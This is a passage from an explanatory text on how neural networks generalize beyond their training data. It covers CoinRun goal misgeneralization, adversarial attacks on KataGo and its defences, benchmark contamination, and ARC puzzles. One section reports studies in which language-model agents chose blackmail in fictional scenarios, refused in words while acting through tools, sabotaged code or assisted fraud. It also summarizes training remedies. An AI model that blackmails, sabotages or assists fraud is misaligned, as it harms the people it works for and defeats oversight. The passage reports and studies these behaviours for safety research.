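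Training that stops slightly short of the best average reward, 10, might still produce the policy that always runs right, which averages 9.91. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) therefore proposes a different objective, based on regret. An agent's regret in a level is the best possible reward minus the reward it earned. The policy that runs right has an average regret of only 0.09, but its regret is 10 in any level where it misses the coin, so a method that minimises the largest regret would reject it. The paper proves that goal misgeneralisation can survive when training approximately maximises the average reward, but not when it approximately minimises the largest expected regret. In grid-world experiments, existing regret-based methods were more robust than ordinary training, though they did not always find the policy that minimises the largest regret. These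 methods can also choose only from levels that the designers' software can generate, so at least some of those levels must have the coin elsewhere for the methods to help.

Armstrong and colleagues tried to repair the agent without giving it any rewards in the new levels. Their program, ACE, compared the training data with unlabelled images from 50 new levels and produced two candidate rewards, one for reaching the end and one for getting the coin. A person then picked the coin reward, which supplied information that the original rewards lacked, and further training raised the success rate from 59.13% to 71.70%. An agent that pursued the average of both candidates, without the person's choice, reached 65.42%. The result comes from one game, and the method is proprietary to Armstrong's company, Aligned AI.

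### Whether the agent has a goal

One objection to the word "goal" is that it implies the network represents an outcome and works towards it. A policy of pressing right and jumping over whatever comes next would produce the same runs.

Langosco and colleagues' own results give the objection some support. When they made the end wall permeable, the agent went through it and kept moving right in all 114 cases, so it was not heading for the wall. Their training method uses two connected networks, an actor that chooses the moves and a critic that estimates future reward. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, and the presence of a visible coin made no discernible difference. The actor and the critic had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin, and it is hard to say which would be the agent's goal.

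For CoinRun the objection is convincing, because "moves right" predicts the agent's behaviour at least as well as any goal does. The mazes are better evidence for goals. Each maze has different walls, so the agent has to find a new route to the same corner, and moving in a fixed direction wouldn't get it there. In another game, agents earned rewards for opening chests, and opening a chest used up a key. They trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. When researchers tested them in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agents went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, although half the keys were useless.

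Langosco and colleagues do not claim that their networks search internally for ways to reach a goal. The 2025 paper on regret likewise describes policies that behave "as if" they were pursuing a substitute goal. Whether or not the networks do this, a designer who only watched the agent in training would have predicted the wrong behaviour in the new levels.

### An opponent trained to beat KataGo

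The CoinRun researchers knew which situation they had left out of training, but nobody knew what was missing from the training of KataGo, a Go program, until another program found it.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid. They try to surround territory and can capture enemy stones by surrounding them. The Go program KataGo learned through self-play, or playing against itself. Its network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search looks ahead through possible continuations before each move. Researchers measure this search in visits, roughly the number of positions it examines. With 4,096 visits per move, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players.

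In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent solely to beat the Go program KataGo. It played against fixed copies of KataGo, learned only from its own side of each game, and used KataGo's network to predict the replies to its moves. It started with random weights and faced early, weak versions of KataGo first, then stronger ones, then ones with more search.

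The first opponent won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without search, by getting it to pass too early and end the game while behind on points. The researchers added a rule to KataGo that prevented this, and the opponent then lost all 1,000 games. When they repeated the training against the corrected program, they got a second opponent that led KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured the whole ring.

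This second opponent won all 1,000 games against the original KataGo when KataGo played without search, and 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo searched with 4,096 visits. It still won 82% of 50 games at a million visits and 72% of 50 at ten million, which takes over an hour per move on high-end home computers. Training it took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. Human amateurs beat it, so it is not a strong player.

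In these games, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the strategy from the game records and used it without computer help to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program online.

KataGo's superhuman record did not reveal the weakness because it averages over the positions that came up. In self-play, both sides have the same strengths and blind spots, so neither has much reason to build a ring or to attack one correctly. If such rings decided one self-play game in a million, misjudging all of them would affect only 0.0001% of results. An opponent that creates a ring in every game makes rings a million times more common. Pagnoni and colleagues' bound multiplies the training error by that factor, so even a nearly perfect record does not guarantee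 good play against such an opponent.

### Defences against known and new attacks

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which a ring was forming. By May 2023, the original opponent won none of 50 games against a version that used only 32 visits. After Wang and colleagues trained their opponent further against the improved KataGo, the opponent won 47% of 400 games against it at 4,096 visits, using a slightly different ring.

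Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this defence and two others on later versions in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). The table gives the results for opponents newly trained to beat each defended program.

| Defence | New opponent's strategy | Defender's visits per move | Opponent's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in self-play (December 2023) | Inducing KataGo to give away two stones | 512 | 91% |
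| Ring positions in self-play (December 2023) | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same, with newer attacks added (May 2024) | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring with a small group inside | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Long ring | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Long ring | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

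Each round of the second defence trained KataGo against the latest opponent in 18% of its games, then trained the opponent to beat the updated KataGo. Given enough search, the final KataGo beat all the opponents from earlier rounds. But the last opponent still won 42% of the time, and a separately trained one won 81% at 512 visits, although its training used less than 5% as much computation as KataGo's. This separately trained opponent almost always lost at 4,096 visits, so the defence made KataGo harder to beat.

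The third defence used a different network design to test whether the original design caused the weakness. KataGo uses a convolutional network, and its developer had suggested that the network might use a local rule to determine whether stones are safe, and that this rule fails for large groups. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a program that used a vision transformer, a transformer adapted to images, but it had the same weakness. They consider self-play the most likely remaining cause, though they do not rule out that a much deeper transformer or another design would help.

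Varying 2% of the training levels helped a lot in CoinRun, whereas KataGo kept losing after far more thorough retraining. One reason is that CoinRun's test coins were placed at random, while each new Go opponent was trained to find whatever weakness was left. Another is that the defended networks generalised poorly. People find the different kinds of ring about equally easy to handle, but a network that had learned to deal with one kind could still lose to the next, apparently because it had learned about particular shapes and not about rings in general.

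Training on known attacks protected KataGo well against those attacks but poorly against new ones. Tseng and colleagues think that training on a large enough collection of attacks might still give full protection, but in their experiment finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as defending against them. They also suggest training against a varied population of opponents, or updating the program while it is under attack. Theirs appear to be the latest published tests of KataGo's defences, so it is still unknown whether any of these approaches would work.

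### Safety training in chat and in agentic tasks

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, and until recently they mostly used conversations to do it. These models now also work as agents, using tools to send emails, edit files or query databases. In a conversation, "write nothing harmful" and "do nothing harmful" call for almost the same answers, so chat data barely distinguish them, but a model with tools can do harm without writing anything harmful.

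*The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) reports substantially more rule violations when a model had tools, even for prompts it always refused in plain text. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) found that all six models they tested sometimes refused a request in words while carrying it out with a tool.

Anthropic found a similar gap in its own model, Claude. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) gave the model fictional scenarios in which it could accomplish a task unethically, for example by blackmail. Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option in 22% of runs, averaged over three kinds of scenario. Nearly all of the safety training for that generation of models was chat without tools.

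Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations for the misbehaviour. The safety training or some other part of the training might have rewarded it by mistake, or the safety training might have failed to cover some situations, where the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining, including stories about badly behaved AIs. They favour the third explanation. Further reinforcement learning reduced the misbehaviour, which would be unlikely if the rewards were causing it. Misbehaviour was also more common when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, and so looked less like the character in the safety training.

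They then fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on different kinds of example.

| Added training examples | Amount of text (tokens) | Unethical choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Scenarios like the test, with good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind, with the reasons for the behaviour | 30 million | 3% |
| The same kind, with reasons, in larger numbers | 85 million | 1% |
| Chats advising a person who faces an ethical dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

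The first kind of example helped little, even though every transcript showed the model behaving well in a scenario very similar to the test. The advice chats were much less like the test, because the person had the dilemma and the model had no tools, yet they worked as well as 28 times as much text of the first kind. The quality of the answers also mattered a lot. In the last step of preparing them, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's description of the values it wants the model to have. Without that step, the rate of unethical choices was 19%.

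Training on scenarios like the test also had a drawback similar to the one seen with KataGo. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which received such training, almost never chose blackmail in the test, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not received it. A low score on the familiar scenarios was no longer a good sign of how the model would behave elsewhere. Training on the advice chats also gave better results on a broader assessment.

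Another remedy was to vary the existing chat training. Anthropic added tool descriptions and made the instructions more diverse, while leaving the users' requests unchanged. The tools were not useful for those requests, but misbehaviour in the agentic tests fell substantially. The changes broadened the training data without adding the test situations. Similarly, spreading coins over the last 20% of CoinRun levels led an agent to collect coins elsewhere too. Anthropic also trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs, which reduced its blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

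Other studies of training on such documents have had mixed results. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about their intended behaviour before the usual fine-tuning, which substantially reduced misbehaviour in agentic tests. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that a similar method worked on questions close to the training documents, but its effect faded in more realistic chat and agentic tests. In those tests, a model trained on documents about well-behaved AIs scored about the same as one trained on documents about badly behaved ones. The studies used different models and documents, and it is not clear which difference matters.

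Newer models still fail in agentic tasks. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes four more kinds of failure in leading models, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud. These are case studies, so they show that such failures can occur but not how common they are in ordinary use.

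## Language models on reasoning problems unlike their training data

Large language models are trained on vast amounts of text, which most developers do not publish. When a model solves a logic puzzle, nobody outside the company can be sure whether similar puzzles were in its training text. If it fails, the puzzle may have been unfamiliar or just hard. Researchers testing a weather model knew which storms were missing from its training data because they had removed those storms themselves.

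### Training data that outsiders cannot see

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models* that the usual comparison between one training distribution and one test distribution does not fit foundation models. One reason is that these models are trained in several stages, each with its own distribution. A request for code in an unusual format may be in-distribution for pretraining, which covered many kinds of code, but out-of-distribution for fine-tuning, where the instructions had a standard layout. If the model answers badly, it has probably misinterpreted the instruction, which more code in pretraining would not fix.

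The other reason is that outsiders may see little of the data used in any stage of training. Wang and colleagues call a training distribution fully observable if a representative sample of it is available, partially observable if only summary statistics or an unrepresentative part is available, and unobservable if no sample is available at all. The pretraining data of commercial models are often partially observable or unobservable. Importance weighting and the Ben-David bound both need examples from the training distribution, so outsiders cannot apply them to these models.

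Researchers get around this by training small models on text they control, altering well-known problems, or posing problems nobody has solved yet.

### Test problems in the training text

Contamination means that test problems or their answers were in the training data, so a high score may partly reflect memorization. It is hard to avoid with public tests because people copy and discuss them online.

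SWE-bench Verified was for a time the standard test of language models' programming ability. It has 500 tasks, each based on a bug report from one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model writes a fix, and hidden tests check it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit in which GPT-5 questioned GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns. All three reproduced the original fix or details of the task text for some tasks. Gemini did so for one task when given only its ID.

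A model can also pass a faulty test from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a parameter called "edit_only" that the task description didn't ask for, and the model's written reasoning mentioned the software version that introduced the parameter.

Other flaws lowered scores. OpenAI's engineers examined 138 tasks that an earlier model, o3, had not solved consistently, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82. Some tests insisted on a detail such as a particular function name, and others checked for features that the description left out. A model that failed all 82 could score at most 418 out of 500, or 83.6%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%. The remaining gap therefore said little about programming ability. (The 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI deliberately examined tasks that had caused trouble.)

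Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed". OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, but later audited it and estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken too.

An audit like this can prove that a model was trained on a task, but it can't prove that it wasn't, because the model may have learned from a discussion of a fix without being able to reproduce the fix itself.

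### Letter puzzles for models trained from scratch

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) avoided the problem by creating all the training data themselves. They studied chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes intermediate steps before its answer. Their models learned two operations on short strings of letters. "Rotate" replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, and "shift" moves the first letter to the end. Given APPL and the codes for rotate and shift, the model should write NCCY as the intermediate step and CCYN as the answer.

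The table shows how often the whole solution was right as the test moved further from the training data. Edit distance measures how much of the output would have to change to make it correct.

| Test problems | Example of training | Example of test | Fully correct | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same pair of operations | Rotate, shift | Rotate, shift | 100% | 0 |
| New pair of familiar operations | Rotate, shift; shift, rotate; shift, shift | Rotate, rotate | 0.01% | 0.13 |
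| One familiar and one new operation | Rotate, rotate | Rotate, shift | 0% | 0.17 |
| Two new operations | Shift, shift | Rotate, rotate | 0% | 0.30 |

The errors in the second row were systematic. Asked to rotate APPL twice, a model should write NCCY and then return to APPL. The models always wrote the intermediate step correctly, but then followed the most similar pattern from training, which here meant shifting NCCY to get CCYN. The few correct answers were coincidences, on words such as ANAN, for which rotating and shifting both give NANA. Of the 456,976 possible four-letter strings, 26 (about 0.006%) have this property, which would account for the 0.01% in the table.

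Models also gave right answers after wrong intermediate steps. Rotating and then shifting gives the same result as shifting and then rotating. Models that had learned only one order answered every problem in the other order correctly, but always with wrong steps.

Models trained on four-letter strings also failed on every string of two, three, five or six letters, and tended to add or drop letters to match the training length. Training on text with more varied lengths reduced the problem. Zhao and colleagues also inserted, deleted or replaced symbols in the prompts, and accuracy fell as the share of altered symbols rose. Some of that loss may be unavoidable, because a model cannot recover a letter that is no longer in the prompt.

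Fine-tuning on a few examples of the new operations repaired the failure. Accuracy rose quickly when these examples made up about 0.015% of the data, which would be about 69 examples in a dataset with one for every four-letter string.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought reasoning is "a brittle mirage" outside the training distribution. The last two rows of the table are poor evidence for this because the models in those tests had never seen the code for one of the operations. They could not know what it meant, and a person would also have scored zero.

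The second row is a better test, but its training data has a gap like the one in Marcus's even numbers, because a rotation in first place is always followed by a shift. The rule "if the first operation is a rotation, shift next" therefore fits every example, and a model that learns it can ignore the second code. Two operations make only four ordered pairs, and leaving out any one creates such a rule. Zhao and colleagues added a third operation, reversal, but still used only two operations in each test, and accuracy stayed below 10%.

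### From small models to large ones

Most of these models were small by current standards, with between 62,000 and 3 billion weights. To check whether size mattered, Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned two existing language models, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B, on the same kind of puzzle. Both scored 100% on familiar pairs of operations. On new pairs of familiar operations, LLaMA scored 8.52% and Qwen scored 0.01%. Both scored zero when an operation was new.

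This is weaker support than it looks, because before fine-tuning both models answered these puzzles at random. They learned the codes only from the artificial examples, which had the same gap as before. The experiment shows that a large model can learn a narrow rule from narrow fine-tuning. A test of what the model learned in pretraining would leave the weights unchanged and explain the two operations in ordinary English.

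Zhao and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the test loss. Like the Ben-David bound, it adds a term for the difference between the training and test distributions to the training loss. If no test problem could have occurred in training, that term alone is twice the largest loss a model can have. The bound is then consistent with any result, from failing every new problem to solving them all.

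The study shows that fluent intermediate steps are not evidence that a model followed those steps to its answer, since the models wrote correct steps with wrong answers and wrong steps with correct answers. How often large models fail on new combinations is a separate question that researchers have to test on large models.

### Familiar problems with the details changed

Altering a familiar problem can leave the method of solving it unchanged but make a memorised answer useless. In an early example, *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Wu and colleagues asked language models to do ordinary tasks under unusual rules, such as adding in base 9. In base 10, 45 + 36 is 81, but in base 9 it is 82, because 5 + 6 is written as 12. The models of the time did much worse on the unusual versions, although the procedure for carrying digits is the same in both bases.

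The best-known test of this kind is *GSM-Symbolic* (2024). Mirzadeh and colleagues took 100 school math word problems from the GSM8K collection and produced 50 versions of each by changing the names and numbers. All 25 models tended to do worse on the new versions, which the researchers took as a sign that the models did not really reason. In a harder variant, adding a single clause to each problem cut accuracy by up to 65%.

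In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) repeated the main test with 20 of the same models and found a statistically significant change in only eight. One difficulty is that there were only 100 original problems. A score of 80% on that many problems has a margin of error of about eight points, so a drop of a few points can easily be chance. Many models declined together, but this adds little evidence because they all answered the same problems. If those problems happened to be slightly easier than their variants, every model would score lower on the variants.

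The variants were harder in one respect, because they tended to contain larger numbers. Długosz and colleagues measured this by adding up the base-10 logarithms of the numbers in each problem. A problem with the numbers 12, 5 and 300 has a total of 4.3, and a version with 48, 9 and 750 has a total of 5.5. Allowing for number size removed the effect in half of the remaining cases. Under all four alternative prompts, which reworded the worked examples, five of the eight models no longer showed a significant change.

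These results are for older, fairly small models. Newer ones still had the problem in October 2025, when *MathRobust-LV* (2025) reported that every recent model it tested lost accuracy on GSM-Symbolic, though some of the problem versions in that comparison needed one or two extra steps. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) applied seven kinds of change to the same 100 problems, at increasing strength. The stronger models mostly handled changes of wording and format. They failed most clearly on questions with impossible premises, such as how many rolls a baker has left after selling 15 out of 12. The correct response is to point out the contradiction. Models tend to give an answer instead, which may be because nearly all textbook problems have one.

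### Longer puzzles and output limits

While *GSM-Symbolic* changed the details of short problems, *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a study by researchers at Apple, used puzzles with fixed rules and made them longer. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Another was River Crossing, in which pairs of people cross in a small boat under restrictions on who may be together. Models trained to reason at length did well on short versions, but their accuracy collapsed beyond a certain size. Including the solution method in the prompt made no meaningful difference.

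*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) objected that some of the answers would not fit within the models' output limits. A Tower of Hanoi with N disks takes 2ᴺ − 1 moves, and the comment estimated that each move needs about 10 tokens. At that rate, a model limited to 64,000 tokens could write out the 4,095 moves for 12 disks but not the 8,191 moves for 13.

The original study's River Crossing test had a different fault, because it counted unsolvable puzzles as failures. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) points out that a boat that holds three people can take at most five pairs across, so the puzzles with six or more pairs had no solution.

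Both objections are correct, but they apply only to the largest puzzles. The Apple researchers replied that most models already failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11 moves. An output limit cannot explain those failures, and the three-pair puzzle is solvable.

A small, constant error rate per move would be enough to make accuracy on the Tower of Hanoi collapse as disks are added, even though the larger puzzles involve nothing new. If a model gets each move right with a probability of 99.9%, it completes 8 disks (255 moves) 77% of the time, 10 disks 36% of the time and 12 disks less than 2% of the time. Descriptions of the puzzle and its solution are common on the web, so the test measures how exactly a model carries out a long procedure more than how well it handles problems unlike its training data. A model that could write and run a program would need only a few lines of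 code to solve the puzzle for any number of disks.

### How pretraining limits reinforcement learning

Much of the recent progress in reasoning comes from reinforcement learning that rewards correct solutions. Researchers disagree about whether this gives a model new abilities or makes it use existing ones more reliably. The question is hard to settle for commercial models because people outside the companies don't know what the pretraining data covered.

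Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, trained models with 100 million weights on artificial word problems. A program generated the problems from networks of quantities that depended on one another, so the researchers could choose the number of arithmetic operations and the setting, such as a zoo or a school. They counted a solution as correct only if the answer and every step were right.

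They measured the chance that a single attempt succeeds and the chance that at least one of 128 attempts does. The second is a rough measure of which problems the model can solve at all. A model that solves a problem in 2% of attempts has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 128. If training raises that 2% to 60%, the model becomes far more useful, but it could already solve the problem before the training.

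Pretraining covered problems with 2 to 10 operations. Further training on problems in that range raised the score for single attempts but not the score over 128 attempts. Reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations raised the score over 128 attempts by up to 42 points. The improvement extended to problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the original model almost never solved. Training directly on the hardest problems was much less effective.

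The level of difficulty matters so much because the training method compares the rewards from the model's six attempts at each problem. If all six fail or all six succeed, the rewards don't differ and the model learns nothing from that problem. The chance of a mixed result is 97% when each attempt has a 50% chance of success, but only 0.6% when each has a 0.1% or 99.9% chance.

A second experiment varied how much of the pretraining data came from a second setting. The models saw problems of all lengths in the first setting, but any problems from the second were the simplest kind, with two operations. Reinforcement learning then used both settings equally. When the second setting had made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, the models failed to transfer their skill to it. At 1%, they solved even problems with 20 operations there. Since the models trained on 10 billion tokens in total, 1%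 was still about 100 million tokens.

Zhang and colleagues' models were small, like those Zhao and colleagues tested on letter puzzles. But even before any reinforcement learning, Zhang's models could sometimes solve problems with 11 to 14 operations, longer than any they had seen. Their training data contained operations in many combinations, whereas Zhao's models had seen at most three pairs. The variety of combinations in training seems to matter more here than model size.

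The 1% threshold applies to these models and this artificial text, and there is no reason to expect the same figure for a commercial model. The mechanism is more general. Reinforcement learning can reward only what the model already does sometimes, so pretraining determines which problems it can learn from at first. As the model improves, it may begin to solve problems that were once too hard, so pretraining doesn't necessarily limit what it can eventually learn.

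### Facts and calculations outside the weights

Wang and colleagues claim that there are two kinds of question a model cannot reliably answer however a developer adjusts its weights, a limit they call the parameter coverage ceiling. The first kind depends on facts that no training stage contained, such as yesterday's news or a private document. This part of the claim is close to true by definition, because weights can only store information that was in the data. The second kind needs exact calculation, such as multiplying very long numbers. The evidence for this part is weaker. It comes mainly from failures of earlier models, and a model that writes out its working can do longer calculations than one that has to answer at once.

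The paper proposes systems that judge how an input differs from the training data, choose a response and check the result. The response might be to search for a document, run a program, adjust the model or decline to answer. The paper acknowledges that such systems fail in new ways, for example by retrieving the wrong document, and that its proof that outside resources extend what a model can do is true by construction. It has no experiments of its own, but it points out that a test score can hide whether the model or its tools supplied what the training data lacked.

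### Problems that nobody had solved

Research mathematics now provides the strongest evidence that language models can go beyond the solutions in their training text. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of unsolved problems. Thomas Bloom, who catalogues them on a website, chose 68 that he considered difficult and important and that were still open in August 2026. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports results for five models, which could try each problem only once and spend no more than $300 and 72 hours on it. They had to write their proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, one by proof and one by finding a counterexample, and the other four models solved none.

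In further attempts with larger budgets and varied set-ups, Astra solved three more, at a total computing cost of over $220,000. It disproved one conjecture in all six attempts but proved another in only one of three.

None of the models can have memorised these solutions, since their training data ended before anyone had found them. That rules out the simplest kind of contamination, but a problem listed as unsolved may already have a published solution. In October 2025, an OpenAI vice president claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems (SiliconANGLE, 2026). It had found existing papers with the solutions, which Bloom had not known about when he listed the problems as open.

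A new proof can also consist of familiar parts. The models in Epoch's test had an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers, and their training text presumably contained many of the same methods. According to Quanta Magazine, one recent AI solution to another problem used a known branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to that problem before. This corresponds to a new combination of familiar operations in the letter puzzles, the case in which Zhao and colleagues' models almost always failed. Their result therefore cannot hold for large models in general.

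How far such a proof is from the training data depends on whether one compares whole texts or single steps. Every new proof is outside the training data as a complete text, as is almost any new paragraph, but perhaps none of the proof's individual steps are. Outsiders can't measure the distance because they have neither the training text nor a measure of similarity that reflects how the model uses that text.

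The failures are also hard to interpret. Mathematicians had also failed to solve the 63 problems that Astra did not solve in any attempt, so its failure may have nothing to do with its training data. Writing a proof in Lean can also be a much larger task than finding it. One AI proof of another Erdős problem took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language and 1.2 million lines in Lean. Failure under one budget was not a fixed limit either. By October 29, 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) page listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved, many of them in a collection of more than 700 proofs that OpenAI had released that month.

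Mathematics also has an advantage over most uses of neural networks because a computer can check the answer. A system whose attempts succeed 5% of the time has a 95% chance of finding at least one valid proof in 60 tries, and Lean will reject the invalid ones. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original question, as Bloom did for the statements that AI had translated. A hospital that gives an X-ray classifier an unfamiliar image gets only one answer and has no program that can check it.

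## Grid puzzles that require learning a new rule at test time

A model may be able to solve an unsolved problem in mathematics using methods that appeared many times in its training data. In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet published a test meant to make such reuse harder. Every puzzle in his Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC, now called ARC-AGI-1) has its own rule, which the solver has to work out from a few examples. Chollet wanted to measure how efficiently a system learns new skills, not how well it performs the ones it already has.

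### A puzzle about falling blocks

An ARC puzzle shows pairs of grids, each up to 30 × 30 cells in up to ten colours. The same rule turns the input grid into the output grid in every pair. The solver gets two to seven pairs and one to three new inputs, and has two attempts to produce each missing output exactly.

Here is a small puzzle of the same kind. In the first example, a blue cell in the top left corner of a 3 × 3 grid moves to the bottom left corner. In the second, a blue cell in the centre moves to the middle of the bottom row. The third is a 4 × 4 grid with blue cells in the top right and bottom left corners. The top right cell moves to the bottom right corner, and the other stays still. The new input is a 4 × 4 grid with two blue cells in its second column, one in the top row and one in the third row. Most people would say that blue cells fall, so the lower cell drops to the bottom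 row and the upper one lands on top of it.

Other rules also fit some or all of the examples. "Move two rows down" fits the first example but not the second. "Colour the bottom cell of every column that contains blue" fits all three, but on the new grid it leaves one blue cell instead of two. People reject this rule because they expect solid objects not to merge. ARC relies on this sort of basic knowledge about objects and geometry, which its designers assume everyone has.

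Neural networks did very badly at first. In a 2020 competition with 913 teams, the winner solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles with a program that searched through combinations of hand-written operations. According to *ARC Prize 2024* (2024), a report on a later competition, no deep-learning entry in 2020 scored above 1%, and the language model GPT-3 scored 0%. Chollet argued that these networks failed because they could only apply what training had stored in their weights and could not adapt to a new task at test time. GPT-3 does not fit this explanation neatly, because it could learn some simple tasks from examples in its prompt, though not these grid puzzles.

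### Learning from examples in the prompt

The simplest way for a trained network to learn a new rule is in-context learning, which doesn't change its weights. For an ARC puzzle, the prompt contains the example pairs and the new input, and the model predicts the missing output.

How new a rule a model can learn at test time depends on how varied its pretraining tasks were. In *Pretraining Task Diversity and the Emergence of Non-Bayesian In-Context Learning for Regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) trained transformers only on sequences of numerical examples. All the examples in a sequence followed the same linear rule, which came from a fixed pool. With a small pool, the models treated every new sequence as if its rule came from the pool. Above a certain pool size, they could also fit linear rules outside the pool.

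Suppose the pool contains only the rules y = x and y = 4x, and the prompt gives the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4). The correct rule is y = 2x, so the answer for x = 3 is 6. A model that selects only from the two rules in the pool will select y = x, because it misses by 1 and 2, while y = 4x misses by 2 and 4. The model will then answer 3.

In *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023) trained transformers on several families of functions. The models were good at recognising from the prompt which family they needed, but did poorly on functions from outside those families. In-context learning therefore also has a training distribution, made up of tasks instead of single inputs. For a model trained on linear functions, a new linear function falls within that distribution, but a new kind of function does not.

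Both studies used artificial data, but early results on ARC look similar. Akyürek and colleagues list scores of 9.0% for GPT-4o and 21.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on ARC's public validation puzzles, compared with 60.2% for the average person. These models were trained on an enormous amount of text, but most of it was nothing like a coloured grid with a hidden rule.

An engineer can also choose pretraining tasks that make the network practise learning, an approach called meta-learning. Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni did this in *Human-like Systematic Generalization through a Meta-Learning Neural Network* (2023). In one of their invented languages, "dax" might mean a red circle and "fep" might mean "three times", so "dax fep" means three red circles. In the next language, the same words meant something else. For each language, the network received a few phrases with their meanings and had to interpret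 new phrases. Memorising meanings didn't help because they kept changing, so training favoured working them out from the examples. The trained network combined words in unfamiliar languages about as accurately as people did, and made some of the same kinds of mistake.

This partly answers Marcus, whose networks could not extend a rule to a word absent from their training data. Lake and Baroni's network had been trained on the word "dax" many times, so it already had a trained embedding for the word and only the meaning was new. The network also failed when a task required longer outputs than those in its training. The changing languages achieved some of what Clark and Karmiloff-Smith had hoped redescription would achieve, but Lake and Baroni had to design them.

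### Training on the puzzle before answering

If a system can't infer the rule from the examples in its prompt, it can train on them, which is called test-time training. The method goes back to work from the early 1990s on fitting a new model around each test input. Yu Sun, Xiaolong Wang and colleagues applied it to deep image classifiers in *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2020).

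Suppose a classifier trained on clear photographs receives a foggy one. The photograph has no label, but a program can rotate it by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and train the network to predict the angle, using the rotation it applied as the correct answer. The network uses the same early layers to predict rotations and to name objects, so a few gradient steps on the rotation task adjust those layers to fog. The network then classifies the photograph. This helps only if features that are useful for predicting rotation are also useful for recognising the object.

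An ARC puzzle offers more to train on, because its examples come with correct outputs. Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, used those examples to build a small training set for every puzzle. Their system works through these steps:

1. It holds out one example and puts the others in the prompt, so the model has to predict the held-out output. The falling-block puzzle has three examples, which gives three such exercises, or six with both orders of the remaining two.
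2. It makes transformed copies. If the program rotates every grid in the puzzle clockwise by 90 degrees, the blocks slide left instead of falling, but the rule is just as consistent. Four rotations, each with and without a mirror image, turn six exercises into 48. Swapping colours adds more, up to a limit of 250 per puzzle.
3. It trains an adapter, a small set of extra weights, on these exercises while the original weights stay frozen.
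4. It solves several transformed versions of the real puzzle, reverses each transformation and takes a vote. The three most common answers within each transformation go forward, and the two most common overall become the system's two attempts.
5. It discards the adapter and starts the next puzzle from the original weights.

The adapter uses LoRA, which replaces a layer's weight matrix W with W + BA, where B is tall and narrow and A is short and wide. If W is 2,000 × 2,000, it has four million weights. B and A together have only 512,000 when B is 128 columns wide, the width Akyürek and colleagues used. The whole procedure took about 12 hours for 100 puzzles on one high-end GPU, or roughly seven minutes per puzzle.

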